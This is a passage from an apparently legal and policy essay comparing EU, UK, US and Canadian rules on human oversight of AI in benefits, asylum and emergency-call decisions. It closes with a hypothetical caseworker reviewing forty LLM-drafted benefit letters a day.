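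| Asylum | Signalling whether an account is credible; flagging discrepancies that bear on credibility | Producing transcripts, translations and neutral summaries that suggest no outcome or next step |

The first example of a high-risk system closely matches the software that Copenhagen tested. It is less clear whether voice agents on non-emergency lines count as high-risk. The Commission takes its idea of an emergency call from telecoms law, where the caller's goal is to get emergency help. A woman who rings because her father sounds muddled may not be seeking emergency help, but the agent's judgement of her call matters just as much.

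The Commission is right to exempt summaries of benefits conversations only if the caseworker was present. The exemption should lapse if a colleague who was not present for the conversation decides the claim.

The Commission's treatment of asylum summaries is harder to defend. Elsewhere in the guidelines, it says that sorting material into "useful" and "less useful" is more than a narrow procedural task. Leaving page 38 of a transcript out of a summary sorts the material in the same way, but without labelling that page "less useful". The Commission would withdraw the exemption from a tool that adds things the applicant never said, which covers hallucinations, but its example does not mention omissions. The guidelines are still a draft, so the Commission could add them.

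### Automation bias in Article 14

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires suppliers to design high-risk systems so that a person can oversee them. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret and override its output, stop the system, and "remain aware" of automation bias. Under Article 26, the agency using the system must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

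This part of Article 14 requires only awareness of automation bias, and there is little evidence that warnings reduce that bias. An agency could comply without measuring how many errors its officials catch. The rule is more specific for software that identifies people remotely from their faces or other physical features. Two competent people must normally confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. Legislators could have required a similarly specific check for benefit refusals.

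EU legislators amended the Act in 2026 without changing Article 14 or the wording of the exemptions, but they weakened a duty to train staff. Under the amended text, published by the Future of Life Institute as *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), organisations must take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI but do not have to guarantee any particular level of it.

The amendments also postponed the high-risk rules. The rules for the listed uses will apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). The rules for AI in regulated products follow on 2 August 2028, and these may cover some emergency triage software because it counts as a medical device. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) attributes the delay partly to the late arrival of technical standards, which tell suppliers how to comply. Only one of these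 standards had appeared by October 2026, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated that month.

Agencies may have even longer for systems they already use. In *Commission´s Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*, written before the amendments were final, datalawgy gave 2 August 2030 as the deadline for systems intended for public authorities. Until the new rules apply, Article 22 of the GDPR remains the main EU-wide test of human involvement in these cases.

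### The United States and Canada

The US has no general equivalent of Article 22. Federal agencies work under M-25-21, an April 2025 memorandum from the White House budget office. It defines an AI use as "high-impact" if the output is a principal basis for a decision that significantly affects someone's rights or safety. AI use in decisions on requests for important federal benefits is presumed to qualify. For high-impact uses, agencies must test the system before deployment, assess its impact, monitor it, train its operators and ensure suitable human oversight. People affected should have access to timely human review and a chance to appeal, where appropriate. Agencies had a year to comply, and their chief AI officers can grant waivers.

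The memorandum largely leaves each agency to decide what oversight is "suitable". It also does not bind states, counties or cities, which run the unemployment appeals and 911 centres described earlier.

*Morgan v. United States* (1936), a Supreme Court case about livestock market fees, set out an older constitutional rule that is closer to the European question. The Court held that "the one who decides must hear". Subordinates could sift and analyse the evidence, but the official making the decision had to consider and appraise it. Under this rule, an LLM's summary could replace the subordinate's analysis, but the official would still have to appraise the evidence.

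This rule is difficult to enforce. When the same dispute returned in 1941, the court said that judges should not normally question officials about how they reached a decision. Officials did have to testify in the humanities grants case, but that was unusual. When agencies make rules rather than decide individual cases, the Administrative Procedure Act's requirement to give reasons partly serves the same purpose.

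Some state laws regulate the disclosure of AI use rather than officials' judgement. California requires state agencies to disclose when they use generative AI to communicate directly with people about services and benefits, and to explain how to reach a human. Since January 2026, Texas has required government bodies, including local ones, to tell people when they are interacting with AI. This requirement appears to cover El Paso's non-emergency bot. Neither law specifies how thoroughly an official must check a draft, and under either law a claimant who never interacts with the software may not be told that AI was used.

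Canada's federal *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* requires more human involvement when a system is likely to do more harm. It covers software that assists an official's judgement as well as software that replaces it. A department first completes a questionnaire that places its system on one of four impact levels. At the two lower levels, the system may decide without direct human involvement, but at the two higher levels, people must intervene at specified points and a person must make the final decision.

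This gives a department less reason to pretend that someone is reviewing routine cases, because it can openly automate small, easily reversed decisions and leave the rest to its officials. At the higher levels, the department still has to distinguish officials who make the final decision from officials who only sign it.

### A caseworker with forty drafts

In a hypothetical case, a caseworker decides claims for a disability benefit. An LLM reads each claimant's form, medical reports and interview transcript, and drafts a letter granting or refusing the claim, with reasons. The caseworker approves 40 drafts in a 450-minute working day, about 11 minutes each on average, and changes the outcome of one. Checking a draft fully against the file takes 25 minutes, so checking all 40 this way would take nearly 17 hours.

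| Rules | What a court, regulator or auditor would ask | Likely answer |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR | Does the draft play the determining role? | Probably, unless the agency can show that she reaches her own view |
| UK Act | Was she meaningfully involved in each decision? | Not where she did not consider the relevant evidence |
| EU AI Act | Is the system meant to assess eligibility, and can she oversee it properly? | High-risk whatever she does; the quota casts doubt on the oversight |
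| US federal memorandum | Is the draft a principal basis for the decision? | Probably, so the agency must provide suitable oversight |
| Canadian directive | How serious and reversible is the impact? | At the higher levels, she must make the final decision herself |

She has the authority, training and opportunity to change any letter before it goes out, so she meets most of the ICO's criteria. Suppose she spends 25 minutes on each of the ten hardest files, leaving under seven minutes for each of the other 30. The ICO's test applies to each decision, so her careful review of the ten does not count as review of the other 30, even though an agency might consider this split sensible and it might well catch more errors than spending 11 minutes on every file. If she did not consider the evidence in the other 30 files, those decisions are solely automated. Because they rely on health data, the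 agency would also need a law or explicit consent to make them.

At 25 minutes a file, she could decide 18 claims a day. The agency could also keep the quota at 40 and openly automate the simplest grants, if the law allowed it, leaving her more time for refusals. Few claimants would object to software that granted their claim, though an auditor might want to check it for overpayments.

The answers change if the software writes only a summary and the caseworker writes the letter herself. Article 22 would probably not apply, and under the Commission's draft guidelines the supplier could claim an exemption from the high-risk rules. In the UK, much would depend on how the ICO interprets its fifth criterion. A claimant who lost because the summary omitted a diagnosis might do better to argue that the caseworker failed to consider relevant evidence than to rely on these tests.
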